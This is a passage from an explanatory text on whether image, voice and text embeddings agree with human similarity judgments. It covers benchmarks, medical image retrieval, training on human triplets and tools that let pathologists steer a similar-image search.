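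A raw percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the chance level and the ceiling. An odd-one-out score of 60% on THINGS is 79% of the way from chance to the 67% ceiling. In a two-alternative test with an 83% ceiling, the same score is only 30% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

### Does a more accurate classifier agree better with people?

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how accurately a wide range of image networks classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used as a standard test, and how often the networks agreed with people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.099, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

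When the researchers built a reference odd-one-out test from the broad categories of another image collection, scores correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, so this result was not due to the format being unsuitable for networks. Better classifiers were better at picking out the image from a different category, but hardly any better at matching people's choices.

Size and architecture (how a network's layers are arranged) made little difference either. The training data and the training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) mattered more. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives got substantially different scores. Networks trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, did better overall. All of these scored higher on food and animals than on objects related to sport or royalty.

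The pattern held on two other sets of judgments, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar ones closer together. More data may not close the remaining gap. Even after Muttenthaler and colleagues used human choices to adjust each network's embeddings, the networks trained on the largest collections reached only 60% to 61.5%, whether they had seen 400 million images or 6.6 billion.

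These existing networks differed in many ways at once. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training objective. They trained one type of network at eleven settings, from purely discriminative (0), where it learns to predict labels, to purely generative (1), where it learns which images are probable. They then compared the results with human data on six benchmarks.

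Only one of the six benchmarks tests similarity directly. People chose which of two distorted image patches was closer to the original, and the network trained at 0.6 agreed with them best. On the other five, which included judgments of gloss and the confusions people make with unclear pictures, the best setting ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so neither extreme was best on any benchmark.

A mixture coming first on all six benchmarks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the eleven settings were mixtures. If the scores were pure noise, this would still happen about 30% of the time. Several benchmarks also require the network to name what is in an image, which a purely generative network never learns to do. The gloss result is more informative. An earlier comparison had found that a generative network predicted people's judgments better than a discriminative one, but the two had different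 architectures. With the same architecture, the purely discriminative network beat the purely generative one, and an even mixture beat both.

### Voices that sound alike

The clearest evidence that a model's accuracy and its agreement with people can differ comes from speech. Developers of synthetic voices often use embeddings to check whether an imitation sounds like its target. They usually choose an embedding model that is good at verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that are better at verification agree more closely with listeners.

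They trained five kinds of network with each of seven objectives, and repeated each of the 35 conditions three times. They measured verification by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. For human similarity, they used ratings from 13 listeners, who had scored how alike two speakers sounded on a scale from 1 to 6.

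Chen and colleagues kept only the 16,905 pairs in which the two recordings came from different speakers. With same-speaker pairs included, a measure that reported only whether the speakers were the same would have had a correlation of 0.715 with the ratings. Similarly, if an image test mixes pairs that share a label with pairs that don't, a model's similarity scores may appear to agree with people's even if they reflect only the labels.

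Across the 35 conditions, the Spearman correlation between verification error and agreement with listeners was +0.07. This statistic compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Since lower error is better, a strongly negative value would have supported the developers' assumption. A value this close to zero means that a condition's rank on verification error was practically no help in predicting its rank on agreement with listeners.

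The training objective made a much larger difference, as one network's results show. Agreement here is the Spearman correlation between the model's similarities and the listeners' ratings.

| Training objective | Verification error | Agreement with listeners | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular prototypical | 1.47% | 0.406 | 33.0 |
| AAM-Softmax | 1.47% | 0.111 | 74.5 |
| AM-Softmax | 1.62% | 0.080 | 98.3 |
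| AM-Softmax, embedding limited to 3 numbers | 20.48% | 0.738 | 1.5 |

The two Softmax objectives train the network to assign each recording to one of 5,994 known speakers. The prototypical objective trains it to place a recording nearest to the average of the same speaker's other recordings. The first two rows have the same verification error, but their agreement differs by a factor of almost four.

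The last column measures how many directions of the learned space the speakers spread over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the speakers' average embeddings along its main directions, the effective dimensionality is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give 100/50, or 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is along one direction. Across the 35 conditions, this number correlated at −0.95 with human agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge voices along few dimensions, while classification objectives spread speakers over many.

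They then forced the network to use shorter embeddings. With only three numbers per embedding, AM-Softmax went from the worst agreement in the study to the best, but it became much worse at telling speakers apart. Liu and colleagues doubted that one space can both match the best classifier and reproduce human similarity perfectly, and this result supports their doubt. The comparison at 1.47% is more encouraging, because changing the objective there improved agreement without reducing accuracy.

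### Exceptions and newer models

Accuracy sometimes matters. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used embeddings to predict how people learn categories and rewards from pictures. Task performance, model size and how well the embeddings separated the classes were among the factors that mattered. One likely reason these results differ from the odd-one-out results is that attending to class boundaries, which classifiers also learn, helps people learn a category, whereas an odd-one-out question lets people compare the pictures in any respect.

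Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models in August 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of these, 34 named objects from their silhouettes more accurately than the human participants, but only four matched how consistently people find the same pictures difficult. On odd-one-out questions about THINGS photographs, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 56.2%, roughly a third of the way from the 39% floor to the 86.3% ceiling. The much smaller GPT-5-Nano scored 54.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 47.6% and GPT-5.4 at 39.2%. These models answered in words, so the scores measure their stated choices, not the distances between their embeddings.

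Training networks to resist tiny, deliberate changes to images, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with ProtoPNet, does not necessarily make them more human-like. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 classifiers trained for such resistance. They agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of two-way judgments, below the human ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%, and the more resistant models did not agree better.

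In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarities between images in each of 162 image models into 50 dimensions, and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. People looked at the 64 images that scored highest on a dimension and reported whether the images had anything in common. They saw nothing in common for 78% of the dimensions that recurred least and 4% of those that recurred most. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better, but a model's performance did not explain how many of these dimensions it had.

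The dimensions unique to one model contributed as much to its similarities as the shared dimensions did. So even in a model that classifies well, a nearest neighbour can be close partly because of features that no viewer could recognise.

### Comparing words and pictures

Outside deep learning classifiers, search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings of text, and multimodal models place text and pictures in one space. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) built the Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark to test both kinds of embedding. Each question shows two pairs, and the participant picks the pair whose members are more alike. A pair can be two words, two pictures, or a word and a picture.

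The researchers recruited 115 adults through public social media posts. Each answered 25 questions, giving 2,875 judgments on 872 different comparisons. The researchers then checked how often each of 12 models gave the higher cosine similarity to the pair people preferred, where guessing would score 50%.

| Models | Comparisons | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 7 text models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Qwen | Two words | 57% to 69% |
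| 5 multimodal models, four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP | All types | 52% to 57% |
| The same 5 multimodal models | Two pictures | 59% to 64% |
| The same 5 multimodal models | A word and a picture | 52% to 56% |

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. The multimodal models did worst on pairs of words, where some fell below 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to match pictures with text may make it worse at capturing fine distinctions between words.

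The participants also disagreed with one another. In the 161 comparisons with exactly two judges, the judges gave the same answer in only 85 (52.8%), hardly more than coin tosses would produce. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. For comparisons with exactly three judges, a similar measure was 0.077.

If two people agree only 52.8% of the time, even a perfect model could match individual answers on at most about 62% of those comparisons. Most of those comparisons must have paired a word with a picture, because the 672 mixed comparisons received only 917 judgments in total, while the 100 word comparisons and 100 picture comparisons received about nine or ten judgments each. The multimodal models' low scores on mixed comparisons may therefore be due more to the questions than to the models. Li and colleagues had paired words at random,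 so people probably often had to judge which of two unrelated pairs was more alike.

The text models' advantage on words is easier to interpret, since both groups of models were tested on the same questions. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement among participants to real differences in how people understand similarity, not merely to error. If two users disagree about how similar two things are, a model with one fixed set of distances can't match both users' judgments.

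### Asking doctors

Specialists probably have firmer standards for judging how similar medical images are. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. None of the public models in the comparison, including several trained on medical images, agreed with the radiologists' choices significantly more often than chance.

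Their study also measured how much nearest neighbours vary between ordinary training runs, which Cain's deliberate stretching of embeddings could not. Two networks trained on the same labelled X-rays, differing only in the random numbers that started the training, shared 6% to 10% of their nearest neighbours. Pairs trained without diagnostic labels shared 41% to 80%. So when a classifier like the pneumonia model displays a similar X-ray, a retrained copy would usually have displayed a different one. Even shared neighbours may not be meaningful, because agreement across models on chest X-rays depended more on the source dataset and the angle of view than on the medical findings.

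*Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (Kabus, Hindel and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for wounds caused by a rare skin disease. A dermatologist made 513 two-alternative choices, and existing image models matched between 50.3% and 67.9% of them. MedGemma, a medical model, scored lowest, while DINOv3, a general image model, reached 66.9%, so medical training did not guarantee a good score. Because only one dermatologist took part, the highest agreement a model could be expected to reach is unknown.

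### Rating the search results for lung disease

In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024) used expert ratings to test a search program for chest CT scans. The case base held 600 scans from 541 patients with obstructive lung disease, in which damaged lungs or narrowed airways make it hard to breathe out. The program measured the extent and size of the damaged areas, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small blood vessels. It compared scans by the cosine distance between those measurements rather than in a learned space.

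For each of 50 query scans, the program retrieved five others, which two radiologists scored in random order. A score of 5 meant that all the relevant features were similar, 4 that two or three were, 3 that one was, and 2 that none were. A score of 1 meant that there was too little disease to judge. On average, the radiologists gave 64.8% of the retrieved scans a 4 or 5, but one did so for 53.2% and the other for 76.4%. Their weighted kappa, which counts close scores as partial agreement, was a moderate 0.52. The average share of scans with a 4 or 5 fell from 81% for the first in the list to 50% for the fifth, so the program's ranking broadly matched the radiologists' view.

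Checking only whether the retrieved scans had the right diagnosis would have missed all this variation. Every patient in the case base had obstructive lung disease, so the program would have scored 100%, even though the radiologists rated about a third of the retrieved scans 3 or lower.

Choe and colleagues also measured retrieval accuracy by testing whether the program could use a patient's follow-up scan to find the same patient's earlier scan. They used patients whose lungs had not visibly changed in about three years. The earlier scan was among the first three results for 60% of the queries and among the first five for 68%. This test is stricter than the radiologists' ratings in one respect, because retrieving a very similar scan from another patient counts as a failure. In those ratings, each radiologist gave at least one retrieved scan a 4 or 5 for nearly every query.

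The patients' own earlier scans also raised the ratings. They made up 34 of the 250 retrieved scans, and if all of them received a 4 or 5, about 59% of the scans from other patients did. A doctor looking for comparable patients would care more about that figure. The radiologists were told to compare the damaged areas and airway walls, which the program had also measured, so some of the agreement was built in. They rated no randomly chosen scans, so it is unclear how many of those would have scored 4 or 5.

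Specific instructions may help raters agree. For *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026), a medical physicist and a resident physician judged separately whether two images matched in scan type, body part and diagnosis. Their kappa was 0.70 before they discussed their differences. They could also read the titles and abstracts of the articles the images came from, which probably made the task easier than judging images alone.

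### Which similarity does the test measure?

Members of the public may judge medical images by how they look instead of by what matters for the diagnosis. They might match two X-rays because both patients are large, or two skin photographs because both contain a coloured patch. A model that copied those judgments would score well on agreement with people but retrieve cases that are useless for diagnosis.

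Further training can make a model's similarity scores agree more with one kind of human judgment and less with another. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) describes a radiology embedding model made by training a more general model further on clinical attributes. After this training, its similarity scores for pairs of reports corresponded better to the number of clinically significant errors counted by experts, and the correlation rose from 0.207 to 0.336. On another benchmark, its correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.428 to 0.246. Whether the model now agrees better with people therefore depends on which of the two judgments a user needs.

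A low score doesn't always mean the model is at fault either. Athreya and Malladi note that when most people misidentify a silhouette, a model that identifies it correctly agrees with them less. If a network detected a real sign of disease that radiologists overlook, its neighbours might look wrong to them. Even when the model and a person agree, they may have different reasons. Born and colleagues found that people's choices can also change with the context in which they see the items.

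Scores depend heavily on which triplets the researchers sample. Suppose a model can tell dogs from furniture but can't tell one breed from another. It always agrees with people when a triplet contains two dogs and a chair, and it guesses when a triplet contains three dogs. The same model scores 87% if 80% of the triplets are the easy kind, but 47% if only 20% are.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses three datasets to test similarity at different levels, from broad meaning to fine visual detail. Most triplets drawn at random from a varied collection such as THINGS compare different kinds of object. But a program that explains a diagnosis has to choose among hundreds of pneumonia X-rays, so the triplets that matter most are those whose three images look much alike.

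## Training a model on human similarity judgments

Triplet judgments can train a model as well as test it. Training penalizes the model when its distances don't match a person's choice, so the learned space gradually comes to reflect what people find alike. Liu and colleagues used this method to produce what they call human-compatible representations, which are embeddings that a network uses to predict labels and that also place cases close together when they look similar to people.

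### A loss with two parts

They started with an image network that already knew ImageNet and trained it further on labelled images and triplets together. For one image and one triplet, the loss is

loss = λ × (−ln p) + (1 − λ) × max(d₊ − d₋ + 1, 0)

The cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The rest of the training loss is the triplet margin loss. In each triplet, a person has chosen which of two pictures looks more like a reference picture. The distance from the reference to the chosen picture is d₊, and the distance to the rejected one is d₋. The triplet loss is 0 only when d₊ is smaller than d₋ by at least 1, the margin.

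Suppose the chosen X-ray is at a distance of 3.0 from the reference and the rejected one is at 2.4. With a margin of 1, the triplet margin loss is 3.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 1.6. If training changes the distances to 2.5 and 2.9, the chosen X-ray is closer, but the loss is still 0.6 because the gap is smaller than the margin. If the distances become 2.2 and 3.4, the loss is 0 because the gap is larger than the margin.

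The weight λ balances the two parts of the loss. With λ at 1, the network learns only from labels, like an ordinary classifier, and with λ at 0 it learns only from triplets and can't predict labels. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for their main results. With that weight, if the network in the example gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.105 and the joint loss at the start is 0.5 × (0.105 + 1.6), or about 0.85.

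### A test on invented insects

Before asking people, Liu and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 pictures of two fictional insect species. Head size and body size determine the species, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. The researchers simulated a human viewer with a weighted Euclidean distance over these four features, and changed the weights to simulate viewers who paid too much attention to tails and texture. Each simulated viewer's score was how often it would name the right species if it copied the label of the insect it found most similar. Scores ranged from 50% to 100%.

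They generated 40,000 triplets for each viewer and then tested neutral support. The results below are for a viewer with a rating of 92%.

| What the network learned from | Viewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.7% |
| Triplets only | 86.8% |
| Labels and all triplets | 88.0% |
| Labels and filtered triplets | 94.9% |
| Labels and triplets derived from the labels | 72.3% |
| Labels and triplets with both candidates from one species | 96.0% |

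Filtering removes every triplet in which the viewer found an insect of the wrong species more similar than one of the right species. This could help simply by giving the network the labels a second time, so Liu and colleagues ran the comparisons in the last two rows. Triplets derived from the labels, which contain no information about perception, reduced accuracy. Triplets whose two candidates belong to the same species can't reveal the labels, but they helped about as much as the filtered ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that information about perception is the main cause of the improvement.

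Unfiltered triplets complicate this conclusion, because adding them made neutral support less accurate than training on labels alone for all five viewers with ratings below 100%. This happens because, if the learned space matched a viewer's sense of similarity perfectly, neutral support would show the most similar insect of each species, and the viewer would choose the more similar of the two. The viewer's accuracy would then equal their rating, which the researchers calculated by copying the label of the most similar insect in the whole case base. Viewers rated at 50%, 80% and 83% reached only 60.3%, 80.1% and 84.8% with unfiltered triplets.

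A space that only reproduces people's similarity judgments therefore can't help them do much better than they already do with those judgments. To help more, it has to place some misleading look-alikes further away than the viewer would.

### Butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

For the experiments with people, Liu and colleagues used 200 photographs of two butterfly and two moth species, and 3,166 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia. Eighty crowdworkers made 50 choices each about the insects, giving 4,000 triplets, and 100 made 20 each about the X-rays, giving 2,000. In 15.75% of the insect triplets and 20.69% of the X-ray triplets, the worker chose a picture from the wrong class. For the user test on insects, the researchers selected a network trained without these triplets.

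Other crowdworkers then classified test pictures with the help of one example from each class, without seeing the model's prediction. In a further condition, the example from the class the model had not predicted was the furthest one instead of the nearest. The researchers used this condition only to evaluate the spaces and do not recommend it in practice.

| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or healthy |
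|---|---|---|
| Nearest of each class, human-compatible space | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest of each class, ordinary space | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random example of each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest and furthest, human-compatible space | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Nearest and furthest, ordinary space | 79.5% | 77.0% |

The ordinary network classified 97.5% of the insects and 97.3% of the X-rays correctly, yet its nearest neighbours helped people no more than random examples did, and for the insects they made people much less accurate. Human-compatible neighbours raised people's accuracy above that with random examples by 17.8 percentage points for insects and 13.2 for X-rays, with little or no loss in the network's own accuracy.

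### Where did the improvement come from?

The new neighbours looked at most slightly more like the test pictures, which can hardly explain the rise in accuracy from 60.5% to 95.3%. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing people a test picture with two neighbours of the same class, one from each space, and asking which was more similar. People preferred the human-compatible neighbour 53.2% of the time for insects and 51.6% for X-rays, where 50% would mean no preference. The X-ray result was not statistically significant.

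The results with the furthest example suggest that the picture from the other class mattered more. When the model's prediction is right, as it nearly always was for the insects, these conditions change only that picture. With the ordinary space, this change alone raised accuracy on insects from 60.5% to 79.5%. Apparently, people had often thought a butterfly looked more like the nearest moth in that space than like the nearest other butterfly.

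Filtering may have kept such misleading pictures out of the human-compatible display. A network trained on filtered triplets never learns which moths people mistake for butterflies, so it may fail to retrieve them as the nearest moths. That would make people more accurate but the evidence less neutral, because the display would leave out the most similar-looking picture from the wrong class.

This explanation is uncertain because nobody asked people to compare the pictures from the other class. Liu and colleagues did make the comparison with a network trained only on the triplets, and the result counts against the explanation, because the network rated the human-compatible space's picture as more similar in 97.5% of cases. But the network was a poor substitute for people. It also predicted that viewers would be 87.5% accurate with either space, while their actual accuracy differed by almost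 35 points between the two.

The reported significance levels may also understate the role of chance. The insect test set contained only 40 photographs, and all 30 people in a condition saw the same examples, chosen by one trained network. Testing more people makes the average for those examples more precise, but it does not show what another network would have retrieved. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that two X-ray classifiers trained on the same labels can share fewer than a tenth of their nearest neighbours. The ordinary network might have done worse than random selection because it repeatedly retrieved a few confusing moths.

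For the X-rays, it isn't clear that training brought the embedding space closer to human judgment. With embeddings of 512 numbers, the ordinary network matched 58.8% of the test triplets. The jointly trained network matched 60.2% when trained on unfiltered triplets and 56.1% when trained on filtered ones. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 72.2% for the unfiltered version.

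The results also come from people without medical training. Half of the workers who judged the insect triplets finished all 50 in under three and a half minutes, or about four seconds per triplet, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments may reflect superficial features. With the best neutral support, lay people diagnosed 79.1% of the X-rays correctly, fewer than if they had always accepted the classifier's answer. Liu and colleagues expect the method to help specialists too but have not tested it with them.

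### Earlier measures trained on human judgments

Researchers had already used human judgments to train general measures of image similarity. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the data behind two of them, LPIPS and DreamSim. LPIPS, from 2018, was trained on small image patches with distortions such as blur, colour changes and compression. DreamSim, from 2023, was trained on about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images that showed roughly the same subject but differed in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The researchers kept only triplets on which six to ten people all agreed. A measure trained on one kind of similarity may work poorly for another. When Liu and colleagues tried LPIPS on their butterfly and moth triplets, its judgments matched people's only about 55% of the time.

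### AligNet

Large vision models are trained on millions or billions of images, and collecting human judgments on that scale would be too expensive. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore trained one model to imitate human judgments and used its judgments to train other models. They call the dataset of these generated judgments AligNet.

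The teacher model, which imitates human similarity judgments, is a version of SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The researchers left the network unchanged and learned a transform of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector added to every embedding. Distances after this transform are Mahalanobis distances in the original space, with M = WᵀW. The researchers fitted W and b to 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about the 1,854 THINGS photographs.

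A penalty keeps W close to a uniform scaling of the whole space, which would leave every nearest neighbour the same. This limits how much W damages the fine distinctions that the teacher has already learned. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes the same concern behind gLocal, an earlier transform by Muttenthaler's group, and reports that naive transforms make models worse at other tasks.

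The teacher also learns how unsure people are. Most triplets have only one answer, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the answers and used it to estimate how likely people are to choose each of the three items. For the knife, the table and the candelabra in the earlier example, the teacher calculates its own probabilities from the similarities of the three pairs. It takes eˢ for each pair, where s is the pair's similarity, and divides it by the sum of eˢ over all three pairs.

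| Item left out | People | Teacher A: similarity of the other two | Teacher A: probability | Teacher B: similarity of the other two | Teacher B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 60% | 2.0 | 59% | 6.0 | 99% |
| Knife | 32% | 1.4 | 33% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Candelabra | 8% | 0 | 8% | 0 | 0.2% |

Both teachers choose the table. If training used only the answer "table", the loss would be 0.52 for teacher A and 0.01 for teacher B, so training would favor overconfidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This divergence is almost 0 for teacher A and 1.22 for teacher B.

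The transform raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 67%. The researchers then passed the ImageNet photographs through the teacher, sorted them into clusters and generated ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned probabilities to every triplet, and the researchers trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce them. This training adjusts weights throughout the student network but penalizes large changes from their original values.

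When the researchers trained students directly on the THINGS answers, without a teacher, the students nearly always became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs when given one example per class. They also agreed with people on THINGS less than the AligNet students did, probably because 1,854 photographs are too few to train a large network without overfitting.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people to measure the effect at different levels of detail. The ranges below cover seven student models.

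| Images in the triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The models can score higher than the last column, which shows how often the average person agrees with the majority. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. For triplets from three different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

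The improvement was largest for broad distinctions, such as animals versus furniture. Choosing among pneumonia X-rays is more like the comparisons in the last row. On those, the best model agreed with people 62.9% of the time before the training and did no better afterwards, although the weaker models caught up with it.

### Keeping the explanation faithful

A jointly trained network uses the same embedding to make its prediction and to find neighbours. If training moves two X-rays closer together in that embedding because people find them alike, the classifier also receives more similar numbers for them. The displayed case can therefore show something about how the network processed the new one. A neighbour found by a separate similarity network, such as the look-alike butterfly, can't show this because that network plays no part in the prediction.

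The same problem can arise with AligNet. Suppose a hospital keeps its original classifier and uses an aligned copy only to find similar cases. Although the copy is derived from the classifier, the prediction and the cases now come from different embedding spaces. To keep the explanation faithful, the hospital would have to make its predictions from the aligned embeddings too.

Even when prediction and retrieval use the same space, the nearest case may not reflect the reasons for the prediction, because the model can give a feature much more weight than the distance does, as in the house-price example. The nearest X-ray may match the new one in visible haze but not in a faint sign, invisible to people, that determined the prediction. Comparing contributions to the prediction, as Kenny and Keane did, would reveal the difference.

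### What alignment may cost

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on human judgments helps or harms its performance on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that AligNet training improved accuracy with one labelled example per class in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen to mislead image classifiers.

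Most of the improvement on the one-example tests, however, came from learning from the teacher rather than from the human data. In a control experiment, students that learned from the original teacher, without the transform, gained nearly as much. Human judgments added a small further improvement in 80 of 110 comparisons. They had a much larger effect on agreement with people, which on THINGS was 46% to 50% without the transform and 59% to 63% with it.

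Sundaram and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they trained models on the DreamSim triplets. Aligned models were better at finding images with the same number of objects in 35 of 36 comparisons. They were also better at matching shoppers' photographs of clothes to shop pictures, but worse at classifying natural photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the triplets also hurt fine-grained tasks because images that look alike may belong to different categories. This is a concern for diagnosis too.

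In one test, though, the aligned models helped with medical images. The program retrieved the three nearest labelled images and gave them to a separate vision-language model, which classified the new image more accurately than it did with neighbours from the unaligned models. The results also depended on the kind of judgment used for training. Training directly on THINGS made counting and clothes retrieval worse, while training on judgments of the distorted image patches used to develop LPIPS had little effect.

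*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve classification reduced agreement with people about distorted images. Pursuing accuracy can therefore make a model less human-like. It doesn't follow that making a model more human-like must reduce its accuracy, since Liu and colleagues' jointly trained networks lost little or none.

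Alignment may also hide features that are useful to the model but that people can't perceive. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how well people could understand the features inside six vision models. Participants saw examples of a feature, then clicked where they expected it in a new image or described it in words. They understood the features of four large general-purpose models less well than those of an ordinary classifier of similar size. The researchers suggest that the large models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to a person. Models that agreed with people about broad categories had more understandable features, but agreement about fine detail made no clear difference. These correlations are tentative because the study included only six models.

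*Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared the model DINOv2 with a version aligned to human similarity judgments and found that people understood the aligned version's features significantly better. Those features were also concentrated in smaller areas of the image and "less visually rich", so some of the gain in clarity may have come from losing detail. In radiology, that detail could include an early sign of disease that nobody has learned to look for. If alignment removes it, the diagnosis may suffer. If the classifier still uses it but it barely affects the distances used to choose similar cases, the displayed cases will look convincing but omit part of the reason for the prediction.

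Human similarity judgments also reflect the annotators' habits and prejudices. Liu and colleagues warn that judgments on X-rays from one gender or racial group may not apply to other patients, and could make the model's later decisions unfair. With AligNet, a bias in the THINGS answers could pass through the teacher model into ten million generated judgments, and then into every student model. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that people's judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. They also note that people and cultures may differ in what they find similar, and that their models don't account for the context in which someone compares two images.

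## Letting the user say which kind of similarity counts

A model trained on human similarity judgments still has one fixed set of distances, but the features that matter to a doctor can change several times during a single diagnosis. For *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) met three pathologists about every two weeks over several months to learn what pathologists needed from a search for similar images. Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, often to diagnose cancer. They give prostate cancer a Gleason grade, which indicates how severe it is likely to be and usually determines the treatment. Tissue of different grades can look alike.

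When the researchers showed the pathologists search results, the pathologists wanted to control which features counted. One wanted the program to match a particular gland. Another pointed out that a pathologist might care about inflammation at one moment and want the program to ignore it the next. Some features, such as a gland, occupy one part of the image, while others, such as a pattern the pathologists called "silky", cover all of it. The answer to Goodman's question about the respect in which two things are similar therefore changed from moment to moment, and only the pathologist could give it.

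### Three ways to change the query

Cai and colleagues built a search program called SMILY, which represents each image by an embedding of 128 numbers and shows about 15 nearest neighbours per page with their earlier diagnoses, but does not make a diagnosis itself. *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (Hegde and Cai, 2019) reports that its network learned from five billion pictures of things like dogs and trees, and no pathology images. SMILY has three tools for refining a search, all of which change the query and leave the network and the distance measure unchanged.

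With the first tool, the pathologist crops the image to the part that matters. The program calculates an embedding for the crop and compares it with the embeddings of stored pieces of a similar size.

With the second, the pathologist picks search results that show the right feature. The program averages their embeddings and searches around the average, ignoring the original image. If the chosen results lie at (4, 4) and (6, 6) on the graph paper, the new query is (5, 5).

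The third tool is a set of sliders, each of which asks for more or less of a named concept. One concept is fused glands, which help to distinguish grade 4 from grade 3. Two pathologists marked which of 100 images showed each concept. For each one, the program found the flat boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the concept from those of images without it. The concept direction V is an arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept. If q is the original query and t is the slider's setting, the new query is

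q′ = q + tV

Suppose the patient's tissue is at (3, 2) and the direction for fused glands is (2, 1). Setting the slider to 0.5 moves the query to (4, 2.5).

| Stored image | Position | Distance with slider at 0 | Distance with slider at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, grade 3 | (2, 2) | **1.00** | 2.06 |
| B, grade 4 | (5, 2) | 2.00 | **1.12** |

The nearest image changes from A to B once the slider passes 0.25. The closest match now has a more serious diagnosis, although the patient's tissue has not changed.

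New concepts are easy to add because the network needs no retraining. Directions learned from 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those learned from all the labels. Reducing a concept was harder than increasing it, because users who asked for fewer fused glands expected separate glands but sometimes got images with no glands at all. The researchers fixed this by learning the direction from a comparison of fused glands with the opposite concept, instead of with random images that lacked fused glands.

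### Better searches, but not measurably better diagnoses

Cai and colleagues first checked whether the tools changed the results as intended. Pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the requested feature appeared in the search results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Query images | Rating before | Rating after | Cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
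| Crop | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Chosen examples | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept slider | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

These ratings don't measure whether the new results still resembled the patient's tissue in other ways. The sliders could also bring in features that nobody had requested. When another pathologist looked at the images for fused glands and guessed the concept, they named fused glands and three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. At its highest setting, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue whose small dots look like tightly fused glands.

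In the second evaluation, 12 pathologists with an average of 9.8 years' experience each assessed six prostate images that other pathologists had disagreed about. They used SMILY for three and, for the other three, a conventional program that simply listed the nearest images in order. They gave these average ratings, again out of 7:

| Question | Conventional program | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
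| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Capability of the system | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 2.7 | 5.6 |

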